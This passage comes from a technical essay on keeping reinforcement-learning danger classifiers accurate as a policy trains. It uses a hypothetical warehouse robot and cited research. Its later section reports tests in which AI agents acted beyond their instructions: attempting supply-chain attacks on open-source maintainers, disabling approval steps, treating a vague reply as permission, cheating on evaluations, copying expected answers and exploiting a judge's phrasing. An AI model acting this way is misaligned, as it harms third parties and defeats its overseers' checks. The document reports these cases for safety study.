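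| Weaker checkpoints | The older policy's | The current policy may have learned to recover |
| Examples written by people | No policy's | People favor certain kinds of failure |

Perturbed starting states are usually the simplest choice. The current policy acts from the first step, so the labels are right for those states, and the engineer only has to check that the states are plausible. Plausibility is easy to get wrong. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent partly on deliberately difficult tracks. When they later looked for old failures to rerun, they found that fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur under normal conditions, and the agent had not failed on any of those.

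An adversarial environment changes what happens after the start, so the danger of a state depends on the adversary as well as the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) defines the safety of a state for a pair of policies, one that controls the agent and one that works against it. If the warehouse simulator had a forklift driver who aimed for the robot, the danger at the crossing might be 0.9. That number would suit a worst-case guarantee, but a classifier trained on it would overstate the danger from ordinary forklifts.

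Weaker checkpoints fail often enough to help rank test conditions, but their labels go out of date just as replayed labels do.

Another approach is to keep the current policy and change the incentives. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives language models tasks in which breaking a rule gives them an advantage, although they can also complete the task within the rules. It checks by execution whether they broke the rule, and the failures it finds are the model's own. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) goes further and collects a new set of failures from the current policy in every round. This keeps its examples up to date, but a method that waits for the policy to fail gets fewer examples as the policy improves.

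### Human-written failures in text

The best-documented attempt to make a classifier reliable by deliberately producing failures is *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. The language model didn't change, so the study tested only the classifier.

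After training a baseline classifier on ordinary stories, the researchers attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. First, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored below 0.05. Then the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. Finally, contractors rewrote passages describing injuries, using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

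Attacks became harder. With the tool, a contractor took an average of 13 minutes to fool the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. But on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the baseline missed two injuries and the retrained classifiers missed three, two and two. The baseline missed so few that this test could hardly have shown an improvement, partly because it used a strict threshold that also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

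Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later the same year, is more critical than the paper. The training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and the team could still find blatant injuries that the classifier accepted, one of them after about 40 minutes. The team suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize signs of the attacks without getting better at identifying injuries. Many contractors had also reused a few simple tactics, and most of their examples were borderline cases. The team advised rewarding people for finding the worst failures instead, and retraining much more often.

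In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler explains why the team didn't limit contractors to passages that the language model would plausibly write. The limit would have made the contractors' work harder and, more fundamentally, a model trying to get something past the filter could write unusual passages. He accepts that staying close to normal text is better for reliability on normal text. A reinforcement-learning policy falls between a model that is trying to evade the filter and one that produces normal text, because it can exploit the classifier's errors without intending to.

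Later work has moved from using human attackers to testing which manufactured examples train classifiers that also work on real ones. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. It compares training examples that the monitored model produced naturally, in response to incentives, or when prompted to, as well as examples that did not come from that model. Probes for behavior that is visible in the text generalized well, but probes for deception and other behavior that depends on intent were much more sensitive to a change of domain. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers a partial remedy, which is to restrict a probe to a few directions in the activations. In tests on one model and three datasets, these restricted probes nearly matched probes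 trained on the test data.

### A thousand visits to the crossing

In the warehouse, a policy rewarded only for failures would be of little use. Like the contractors, it would repeat the attack that works, driving the robot off the ramp edge every time because that doesn't require a forklift. Requiring it to stay close to the late policy wouldn't help, since the late robot passes the edge 67 times as often as the crossing. The engineer therefore needs to set a quota of visits for each place.

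Suppose the engineer trains a second policy in the simulator to drive to the crossing and hands control to the late policy on arrival. The late policy then acts for 5 steps, and the outcome becomes the label for the state where it took over. Of 1,000 such visits, about 500 end in a collision. The uncertainty in the estimated danger is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.03,

so the 95% interval is about 0.47 to 0.53. An ordinary record of 100,000 late steps contains 60 at the crossing and gives an interval of 0.37 to 0.63. If each directed visit takes 20 steps to arrive and 5 to observe, the thousand visits cost 25,000 steps. The late robot would need about 1.7 million ordinary steps to spend a thousand of them at the crossing. These figures assume that the visits are independent, so the forklift's movements have to vary from one visit to the next.

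Adding the directed visits to the ordinary late record gives scores of 0.005 at the edge and 0.50 at the crossing. The total cost at the usual threshold is therefore 4,020, the same as with rerunning, but the engineer doesn't need any saved snapshots. The extra visits distort averages over the whole warehouse, though not the score at the crossing. To estimate the overall danger rate, the engineer has to weight each of the 1,060 crossing steps by 60 / 1,060, or about 0.06.

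The same method can correct the classifier's score for the wet shortcut. A thousand visits there would produce about 300 failures and raise the score from 0.02 to 0.30, give or take 0.03. The higher penalty would then outweigh the shortcut's extra reward, even if the robot hadn't discovered the route yet. But someone has to think of sending the robot there, and choosing test locations by the classifier's own score would favor other places. Testers might instead look for places where several classifiers, trained on different parts of the data, disagree. Ziegler tells Filan that labeling the passages on which such a group disagreed used labels more efficiently, though the gain was too small to include in the paper.

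### Failures the real policy would never produce

The second policy must hand over control when it reaches the ramp edge. Suppose it stays in control for 1,000 visits, and 795 of them are dangerous because it never brakes. Pooling these visits with 4,000 ordinary late steps at the edge, of which 20 are dangerous, raises the score there from 0.005 to 0.16. Every label is accurate, but most of the failures come from a policy that the engineer will never use.

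The second policy may also reach a place in a way that the late policy wouldn't. If it enters the crossing at twice the late robot's usual speed, the late policy may be unable to avoid a collision that it would never have caused. A classifier that doesn't receive the speed will assign the extra danger to every visit. To check for such differences, the engineer can train a small model to tell directed arrivals from ordinary ones at the same place. If the model can tell them apart, they differ in some way that might affect the danger. The danger classifier could then learn to recognize the second policy's driving, much as Redwood Research suspected its classifier had learned the marks of an attack. Handing over a few steps earlier gives the late policy time to slow down and makes the arrivals more alike.

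Some failures that the current policy wouldn't produce are still worth keeping, because the penalty may be the only thing preventing them, as it may be at the crossing. The engineer can discard a crash at a speed the motors can't reach, because no amount of training could produce it.

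## Updating the classifier while the policy trains

A thousand directed visits to the crossing give the right score for one checkpoint, but the score can go stale again as the robot keeps training. Continual updating means retraining the classifier on new data throughout the run. It can also correct the score for the wet shortcut, even if no one suspected a problem there, because the robot's collisions there become training data once it starts using the shortcut.

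### When to update

An engineer can start an update at a fixed interval, after a set number of new failures, or when a drift alarm shows that scores no longer match outcomes. The table applies each rule to the two warehouse policies, assuming each collision accounts for five dangerous steps.

| Trigger | Early policy | Late policy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000 steps | 1,000 new collisions | 10 new collisions | Slow early on, and little new evidence later |
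| Every 20 collisions | Every 2,000 steps | Every 200,000 steps | A policy that stops failing never triggers an update |
| Drift alarm after 100 steps in a place | 1,000 steps for the ramp edge | 2,500 steps for the edge, 167,000 for the crossing | Slow wherever the robot seldom goes |

The drift alarm compares how many dangerous steps the scores predict in each place with how many occur. In 100 late steps at the ramp edge, the frozen classifier predicts 40 dangerous steps, but usually one or none occurs. In 100 steps on the wet shortcut, it predicts 2, but about 30 occur. The alarm needs a strict significance level because the engineer repeats the test so often. With 100 checks in each of four places, a 5% level would give about 20 false alarms, and a 0.1% level would give fewer than one.

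The rules compensate for each other's weaknesses, so it makes sense to use all of them and update when the first one fires.

### How far back the data should reach

The simplest approach is to train only on recent data. A classifier trained on the latest 100,000 steps, which include 4,000 at the ramp edge and 60 at the crossing, learns a danger score of 0.005 for the edge and 0.50 ± 0.13 for the crossing. Both scores are correct, and the method requires no saved snapshots or directed visits. But if it uses only 10,000 recent steps, about 6 are at the crossing, and the uncertainty in the crossing's score grows to ± 0.40.

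Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the steps as independent. Suppose each pass through the crossing takes five steps and half the passes end in a collision. Then 100,000 steps contain 12 passes, and the uncertainty is ±0.28. A window of 10,000 steps contains about one pass, and 55% of such windows contain no collision at the crossing. Those windows provide no evidence from which a classifier could learn that the crossing is dangerous.

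The next table shows the average cost over 200,000 late steps, with the usual costs and alarm threshold of 0.01. These averages hold if collisions occur at random and a place without recorded collisions scores zero.

| Training data | Chance of no alarm at the crossing | Chance of alarms at the edge | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 10,000 steps | 55% | 33% | 8,570 |
| Latest 100,000 steps | 0.2% | 5% | 4,240 |
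| Early record (frozen classifier) | 0% | 100% | 8,020 |
| Unlimited late data | 0% | 0% | 4,020 |

Updating on the short window works worse than never updating. The classifier forgets the crossing and also overestimates the danger at the edge, where a single collision makes 5 of 400 steps count as dangerous and raises the score to 0.0125.

A longer window includes data from earlier policies, and even a little of it does harm. If just 510 of the 100,000 steps come from the early policy, the score at the edge exceeds 0.01 and the false alarms return.

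The engineer can avoid this conflict by keeping the latest 4,000 steps from each place instead of limiting the total number of steps. The edge data then come entirely from the late policy, while the crossing data include all of the early record. The classifier learns a danger of 0.005 at the edge and 0.50 at the crossing, where it now has 2,060 steps of data instead of 60. This is replay with a separate cutoff for each place. It relies on the danger at the crossing staying the same, which the drift alarm can check, though slowly.

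Updating also corrects the score for the wet shortcut. If the robot spends 0.5% of its steps there, 100,000 steps include 500 on the shortcut, and 150 of those are dangerous. The update raises the score to about 0.30, and the higher penalty makes the robot stop using the shortcut. By then it has had about 30 collisions there, whereas a drift alarm after 100 steps on the shortcut would have limited them to about 6.

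### Old weights or a fresh start

Training can continue from the classifier's current weights or start again from random ones. Continuing is faster, and the network keeps some of what it learned from data no longer in the window. It may also keep old errors, such as the high score at the ramp edge. A fresh start removes those errors, but then the window has to contain every kind of failure the classifier should recognize.

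Srinivasan et al. and Bharadhwaj et al. both continue training the classifier from its current weights, and neither group tests retraining from scratch in its main experiments. Training a danger classifier usually takes few resources compared with running the agent, so an engineer can often train both versions and compare them.

### An update procedure with a rollback rule

The numbers in this procedure suit the late warehouse robot and would need adjusting for other agents.

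1. Start an update after 100,000 steps, 20 new collisions or a drift alarm, whichever comes first.
2. Save the policy, the state of its training algorithm, the classifier, the alarm threshold and *λ* together as one checkpoint.
3. Set aside a fifth of the new episodes for testing, and leave out steps whose outcome is not yet known.
4. Train one candidate from the current weights and another from scratch, using the latest 4,000 training steps from each place. Undo any batch balancing.
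5. Test both candidates and the current classifier on the new test episodes and on a permanent set of old failures, rerun under the current policy. Reject a candidate if it misses more failures of any type, exceeds the false-alarm budget or predicts clearly too much or too little danger in any place.
6. Find the places where the better candidate lowers the score most, and send the current policy there in the simulator.
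7. Train a copy of the policy with the candidate's penalty for 100,000 simulated steps. Compare its failures with those of a copy that keeps the old penalty.
8. If the candidate passes, put it into use. Where its score is higher than the old one, apply the new score at once. Where it is lower, move only halfway.
9. Count collisions over the next 100,000 steps. If there are 20 or more, restore the whole checkpoint from step 2, keep the new failures as training data and go back to step 3.

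Leaving out unfinished steps matters most when many simulated robots train in parallel. With 2,000 robots, 100,000 steps is only 50 per robot, and the last five don't have complete labels. A failure immediately settles the labels of the steps before it, but a safe label takes five steps to confirm, so keeping only the steps with known outcomes would exaggerate the danger. The engineer should therefore drop the last five steps of every robot, whatever happened in them.

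The test in step 5 has to use new episodes, like any check for staleness. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI systems that modify themselves. It forbids adopting a change that has passed only old tests, and it bars the process that proposes changes from editing the acceptance criteria. For a danger classifier, this means fixing the limits in step 5 before training the candidates. New episodes alone don't provide enough data on rare places. A fifth of 100,000 late steps contains about 12 at the crossing, so most of the evidence there has to come from the old failures and the directed visits.

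Steps 6 and 7 are for finding damage that a test on recorded data can't show. A lower danger score makes a place more attractive to the policy, but the policy's behavior changes only after it has trained with the new penalty. Without a simulator, the engineer has to rely on the slower change in step 8 and on a human ready to stop the robot.

Moving halfway also has a drawback, because the score at the ramp edge falls only from 0.40 to about 0.20 after the first update and takes seven updates to get below the alarm threshold of 0.01. If directed visits confirm that the edge is now safe, the engineer can lower the score at once.

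The late robot normally has about 10 collisions in 100,000 steps. If collisions are independent, it has only a 0.35% chance of reaching 20 by chance alone. The rollback rule would detect a tripled collision rate 98% of the time, but a doubled rate 53% of the time. Detecting smaller increases requires counting collisions over more steps.

Rolling back the classifier has to include restoring the policy, because the policy has already learned from the faulty penalty, and the old classifier may be stale for the policy's new behavior. The agent's replay buffer should store rewards without the penalty, so the learning algorithm can compute the penalty from the current classifier.

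### Frozen and updated predictors in published work

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) froze their failure predictor before a pretrained robot policy began its final training, while Thananjeyan and colleagues updated their safety critic after every step. The table lists four methods and their reported failures.

| Method | Predictor during later training | Failures |
|---|---|---|
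| Srinivasan and colleagues | Updated in pretraining, unclear in fine-tuning | 1% in two-dimensional navigation, about 5% for a four-legged robot |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Updated | Up to 50% fewer than earlier methods |
| Li and colleagues | Frozen | 43.6% fewer in simulation and 73.1% fewer on a real robot than without the predictor |
| *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* | Frozen | At most 27 per run in Cart-Pole and 7 for a simulated drone |

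These figures can't show whether updating is better, because the tasks and baselines differ. Srinivasan and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They pretrained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 meters per second, then fine-tuned it to walk at 0.4, with and without updating the critic online. When the critic was updated, the robot fell less often on average during pretraining and earned significantly more reward during fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the higher reward to the updated critic being less pessimistic.

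Srinivasan and colleagues report this comparison in words and a plot, without giving failure rates for the two versions. The 5% in the table comes from a different comparison, in which a robot without any safety critic fell about three times as often. The paper also leaves unclear whether the critic kept learning during fine-tuning. It describes a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy, but its fine-tuning algorithm contains no critic update. The result is therefore moderate evidence for updating the critic during pretraining and weak evidence about what to do afterwards. The safety proof assumes that the critic is accurate and that pretraining covered every state and action the robot meets later, so it does not apply to a frozen critic once the policy goes beyond those states and actions.

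Bharadhwaj and colleagues update the critic along with the policy and train it to overestimate danger. Their training loss raises the estimated danger of actions that the current policy prefers and lowers it for actions already in the replay buffer. The critic is therefore most pessimistic about actions the policy has just begun to favor but has rarely tried, such as the warehouse robot taking the wet shortcut. The researchers also tighten the threshold for accepting an action when the previous round's failure rate approaches the allowed limit. If the rate exceeds that limit, no action passes, and the agent takes the least risky of 100 sampled actions.

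In addition, they limit how much the policy can change in each update, so that the critic's data remain relevant. Their upper limit on the new policy's failure probability includes the term

√(2*δ*) × *γ* × *ε*<sub>C</sub> / (1 − *γ*)²,

where *δ* is the limit on the policy change, *γ* is the discount and *ε*<sub>C</sub> is the largest average effect on failure risk, in any state, of letting the new policy choose one action. Smaller policy steps reduce this term, but it can be enormous. With *δ* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.99, it is 1,400 times *ε*<sub>C</sub>, so the guarantee says nothing useful unless *ε*<sub>C</sub> is tiny.

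The experiments are more encouraging. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Quite a few failures still occurred early on, even with the limit set to zero, because the critic had not yet learned enough. The main experiments compare the whole method with other methods but don't include a frozen version of the same critic.

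Li and colleagues show that a frozen model's danger scores can still change as the policy changes. Their model is a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's situation will change after each action. To score an action, it simulates several steps of the current task policy and adds up the predicted failures. If the policy learns to brake, the simulation includes the braking. The frozen parts describe the environment and what counts as a failure, neither of which depends on the policy. The model's predictions can still be wrong in situations missing from its training data.

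To reduce that risk, Li and colleagues collected failures in simulation by adding noise to the pretrained policy, expecting similar failures during later training. The robot still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task over a million steps. When they replaced the world model with a simpler safety critic, failures increased in all four simulated tasks, including by 92% in a soccer task. They don't say whether they froze the replacement critic, so the difference could come from staleness or the simpler network. They froze the recovery policy because failure data were scarce, and report that this made exploration safer, but they didn't compare the frozen world model with an updated one.

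*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* uses critics that estimate whether a separate, frozen safety policy can still keep the agent safe, so their labels don't go stale as the exploring policy changes. Some runs had no mistakes, but the results depended strongly on which pretrained safety policy the agent used. In Cart-Pole, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, as in the failed run described earlier. In a typical case, the critics' estimates had differed sharply beforehand. The paper recommends using this disagreement as a warning and fine-tuning the safety policy during exploration.

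In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifier gates on self-improving controllers and found that all of them failed his safety conditions. The experiment provides little evidence about updating a danger classifier, because his gates judge proposed changes to a controller's parameters, not the states an agent visits. Also, the gate due for retraining every 50 steps was already rejecting everything after step 42.

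### How a penalty preserves its own mistakes

Updating works at the ramp edge because the late robot still spends 4% of its steps there. Suppose instead that the robot can take a detour that lowers its reward by 0.05 per step. The frozen classifier's penalty at the edge is higher than that, so the robot always takes the detour and never visits the edge. The classifier then gets no new data showing that the robot's braking has made the edge almost safe. With an accurate score, the robot would use the ramp. More frequent updates don't help, because none of them contains an example from the edge.

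When the classifier underestimates danger, as on the wet shortcut, the policy goes there and the resulting collisions correct the estimate. Updating therefore tends to remove underestimates, but only after real failures. Overestimates can last indefinitely because the policy avoids the states that would correct them. A classifier may look well calibrated on every state the policy visits and still keep the policy away from large safe areas.

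A neural network can also lose a correct warning this way. Once the robot stops using the shortcut, its collisions there drop out of the training window, and training on data from other places lowers the shortcut's danger score. When the score falls below 0.10, the penalty is less than the extra reward from the shortcut, and the robot starts using it again. Keeping the old collisions in the training data breaks this cycle, but doesn't show when an avoided place has become safe.

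Someone has to send the policy there to find that out. As with the earlier trial of 200 restarts, 200 simulated visits would be enough to expose the error at the ramp edge, and at 25 steps each they would take 5,000 steps. Switching off the penalty in a small share of simulated episodes can also help, but the policy may keep avoiding the edge because it has already learned to.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* gets the missing data from a learned model of the environment. It mixes actions from a cautious policy and a task policy, so the critic also trains on the kinds of actions it will later evaluate. On a robot arm, the full method raised the rate of safe successes from 38% to 80%. The method also changed how the critic represents failures and how the filter corrects actions, so the effect of the mixed data alone is unknown.

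### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. They considered what happens when someone repeatedly retrains such a model on the data that its latest version produced. They prove that the model converges to a single stable version if

*ε* < *c* / *β*.

Here *ε* limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature *c*, which must be positive, describes how sharply the training loss rises away from its minimum (Perdomo and colleagues call it *γ*). The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable version by at most *εβ*/*c*.

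Suppose the wet shortcut is the only open route, but the robot drives more slowly when the penalty is higher. The danger there is 0.30 − 0.5*F*, where *F* is the classifier's score. If the classifier is just this one number, and its loss is half the squared error, then *c* and *β* are both 1 and *ε* is 0.5. Starting from a score of 0, repeated retraining gives scores of 0.30, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.19, and they settle at 0.20.

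If the robot reacts three times as strongly, the danger is 0.30 − 1.5*F*, or zero if that is negative. The condition fails, and the score alternates between 0.30 and 0 forever. A high score makes the robot careful, the careful robot produces no failures, and the next classifier rates the shortcut as safe. Raising scores at once but lowering them only halfway to the new value, as in step 8, takes the score through 0.30, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.13 before it settles at 0.12.

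A neural network and a reinforcement-learning policy may not meet these conditions. Many different sets of weights can give a network the same scores, so its loss doesn't have the single, sharply curved minimum that the theorem requires. The policy's response can also be abrupt. With the other routes open, the robot uses the shortcut when the score is just below 0.10 and avoids it when the score is just above. A tiny change in the score can therefore move all its visits, so no finite *ε* exists. The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but every earlier penalty the policy trained with still affects its behavior.

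If the conditions fail, the theorem no longer rules out cycling, but retraining may still converge. A smaller *λ* and smaller policy steps reduce the risk of cycling by making the data less sensitive to the classifier. However, the scores can still be wrong after retraining converges. If the robot always takes the detour, a score of 0.40 at the ramp edge can remain unchanged through any number of updates, because the data contain no evidence against it.

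## Applying the procedure to language-model agents that use tools

The update procedure relies on sensors that record every collision, so the warehouse robot's new experience gets its labels within five steps. Language-model agents rarely have comparable sensors. They write text, and a program carries out part of it as commands, file edits or web requests. Developers train these agents with reinforcement learning, and a classifier that scores their actions can go stale as the robot's did. But the agents' failures are harder to recognize, and the agents can acquire abilities that make new kinds of failure possible.

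### States, actions and failures

The state is the transcript so far, including the instructions, the agent's own messages and the output of each command. The action is the next command, edit or request, and the warning horizon is a number of actions. The classifier needs the instructions as well as the command, because the same command may be allowed in one task and forbidden in another. A classifier without the instructions is missing a relevant input, as the robot's classifier was when it didn't receive the speed.

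Harm can also occur long after the horizon. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists flagged actions by OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra in simulated coding tasks. In one case, the model enabled every available action, turned off the approval step for each, and then scheduled an automation. Any damage would have come when the automation ran, perhaps after the episode ended. An engineer can't label such an action by waiting *k* steps, so someone has to judge the action itself.

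A label for whether an action exceeded the agent's instructions stays correct when the policy changes, as Saunders and colleagues' Pong labels did, because it doesn't depend on what the agent does next. A label for "harm within the next 20 actions" can go stale, but both are worth storing.

### Labels from people and judge models

People can't read every transcript from a long training run, so engineers often use a second language model, called a judge, to label them. Suppose a judge flags 90% of dangerous actions and 1% of safe ones. The table shows its labels for 100,000 actions at the two danger rates from the warehouse example.

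| | Danger rate 5% | Danger rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 5,000 | 50 |
| Dangerous actions that the judge flags | 4,500 | 45 |
| Safe actions that the judge flags | 950 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 4% |

At the lower rate, a classifier trained on these labels would mostly learn the judge's mistakes. People can fix that by reviewing everything the judge flags, which takes about 17 hours at one minute per action. The five dangerous actions that the judge missed are a bigger problem, because they are among almost 99,000 other unflagged actions, and a random check of 1,000 would probably find none. To measure the judge's recall, the engineer needs transcripts that she already knows contain failures.

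Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematical language model, notes that about 20% of the labels are wrong in a dataset of solution steps that well-trained annotators labeled carefully.

A judge can perform worse in use than it did in development. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge's agreement was substantially higher on a small tuning set than in general. One agent raised its score by adopting phrasing that the judge scored more highly, without becoming more precise at finding defects. Another copied the expected answers from stored result files. The researchers noticed because those runs passed a test case that was impossible to pass without cheating. They had included that case by accident, but deliberately adding a few would be an easy way to detect such cheating.

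### Restarting a sandbox

Agents usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that an engineer can often copy and restart, much like the saved simulator states in the warehouse. But she can't take back an email the agent has sent or a software package it has published. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, that avoided this problem by using other language models to simulate the result of every command. The model running the simulation could return to an earlier point and try again, and sometimes did so after the agent noticed a mistake in the simulation.

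Most of these runs began in the middle of a task. When a transcript grows too long, an agent continues from a summary of it, called a compaction message. The researchers gave the agent a ready-made summary, which in one example described more than 19 hours of failed attempts to break into a server. The agent then continued for up to 200 turns. The researchers ran each scenario five times.

This takes far less time than repeating the 19 hours, and the current agent itself produces any failure that follows. But the summary may describe a situation the agent would never have got into. Perturbed starting states have the same weakness. Souly and colleagues saw similar behavior in other scenarios without summaries, but they selected those scenarios differently, so the rates aren't comparable.

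### Do failures become rarer?

In the warehouse, failures become rarer as the policy improves. The evidence for tool-using agents is mixed, and in the AISI tests failures were more common in newer models. Souly and colleagues gave three OpenAI models difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They counted how often each model attempted a supply-chain attack, which here meant trying to plant malicious code in open-source software outside the permitted targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

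These are separate models, not checkpoints of one training run, so the increase doesn't show what reinforcement learning did to any one policy. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block Astra's cyberattacks and designed the scenarios to provoke attacks. GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios. The count includes attacks that the simulated software maintainer rejected, but some runs ended before the model got far enough to attempt one, so a larger budget might have raised the rates. Astra also commented more often than the older models that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave that as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase but can't tell how much.

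OpenAI reports in its system card, the safety document published with a model, that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, which are 0.06% and 0.13% of the 54,218 tasks. If the flags are independent, this difference is too large to be chance. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. The comparison would also overstate the drop if the flagging system detected Astra's misbehavior less reliably than Sol's.

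The two results are compatible. An agent has little reason to attack a stranger's software during routine coding, but a strong one when every permitted approach to a challenge has failed. A danger rate for a tool-using agent therefore means little without a description of the tasks, and an engineer should track it separately for each kind of task, as she would for each place in the warehouse. The wording of the instructions also affects the rate. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early tests, it carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, that fell to 4 of 49.

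Failures have also occurred outside simulations. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had acted against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the agents had not been told explicitly how they could use the internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations at least sometimes, including Sol in 12.6% of tests.

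*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models to test whether reinforcement learning itself makes tool-using agents more likely to exploit flaws in how their work is graded. The best test for a danger classifier would run saved checkpoints from a single training run on the same tasks, which none of the comparisons above does. Until someone does this, an engineer should measure the rate at each checkpoint and not assume that it falls. The odds correction can also handle a rising rate, but it requires all kinds of failure to change in the same proportion, and the flags for credential searches show that they don't.

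### Failures that need new abilities

Learning to brake made the ramp edge safer, but new abilities can also make a harmless situation dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run to take control of the network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run by designing experiments and building their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. The attack was authorized, no human defenders took part, and a configuration error made it easier than intended, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company.

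Suppose an engineer had trained a classifier on Sol's transcripts, labeled by whether the agent gained control of the network. All of Sol's attempts failed, so the classifier would score the start of such an attack near zero, though the right score for Astra is close to one. Replaying Sol's examples would make the error worse by pulling the score back down.

Labels that record the attempt avoid the problem. Souly and colleagues divided a supply-chain attack into stages: researching the target, developing the malicious code, creating a fake identity, influencing the reviewer and delivering the code. Many of Astra's runs stalled at the fake identity because the model couldn't solve a CAPTCHA or obtain a disposable email address. A model that can do these things will get further from the same state. If the engineer labels each stage, the classifier can learn from attempts that an earlier model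 couldn't finish.

The transcript before a failure can change too. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The automated reply always told it to use its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A classifier trained on their transcripts would have no examples of an agent asking for permission and then attacking anyway.

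Souly and colleagues also found that their tools for detecting comments about the simulation sometimes missed Astra's, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. They responded by checking each message and each block of reasoning separately instead of searching whole transcripts. This is a documented case of a detector losing recall because the agent had changed, although the tools weren't built to detect danger and the models were separate releases.

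AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents, so they are best at finding failures similar to known ones. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, AISI says that finding failures not seen in any previous model is an "urgent and open technical question". Retraining a classifier on old failures, however often, doesn't solve this problem.

### Retraining a judge during reinforcement learning

The closest published practice is retraining reward models, which are learned models that score a language model's answers during training. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be adequate to supervise the current policy, and retrains the reward model in rounds.

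1. Train the policy for a set number of steps on the current reward model's scores.
2. Build a new training set for the reward model from the current policy's answers.
3. Continue training the old reward model on the new set, mixed with 10% historical data.
4. Make the current policy the new reference model, from which the next round's training must not stray too far, and repeat.

Two rounds improved accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, with most of the gain coming in the first round. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the updated reward model, because the policy also received more training and a new reference model. It also doesn't compare the 10% share with any other.

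The same mixture would only partly help in the warehouse. With a training set of 90,000 late steps and 10,000 early ones, the classifier learns a danger of 0.50 at the blind crossing, based on 127 dangerous steps instead of the 30 in a purely late record. At the ramp edge it learns 0.09, much better than the 0.29 from an equal mixture but still 18 times too high. A threshold of 0.01 would still produce the same 8,020 false alarms.

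Later methods differ mainly in when they update the judge and where its new examples come from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its judge at every training iteration, before the judge scores the remaining data, so that the policy doesn't learn from scores that are one update behind. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) adjusts its written grading criteria only when the scores stop distinguishing between answers. That trigger would be unreliable for a danger classifier. Late in training, nearly all actions should get similarly low danger scores, and a classifier that had stopped recognizing failures would produce the same pattern.

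*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) builds its new training pairs from the changing policy's own outputs, so the examples stay recent and need no outside labels. However, this method can't be relied on to reveal a danger that neither model detects. R2M, a method summarized in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. This resembles Uesato and colleagues' idea of giving a failure predictor information about which policy it is evaluating.

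According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), WebRL trains its reward model on the current policy's attempts at web tasks. The survey still lists keeping judges reliable under prolonged training as an open challenge. Li and colleagues found that a frozen advice model became less useful as the agent improved, so they train the two together. They also adjust the advice model's reward so that the model keeps learning when the agent has little left to improve.

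### From answer quality to danger

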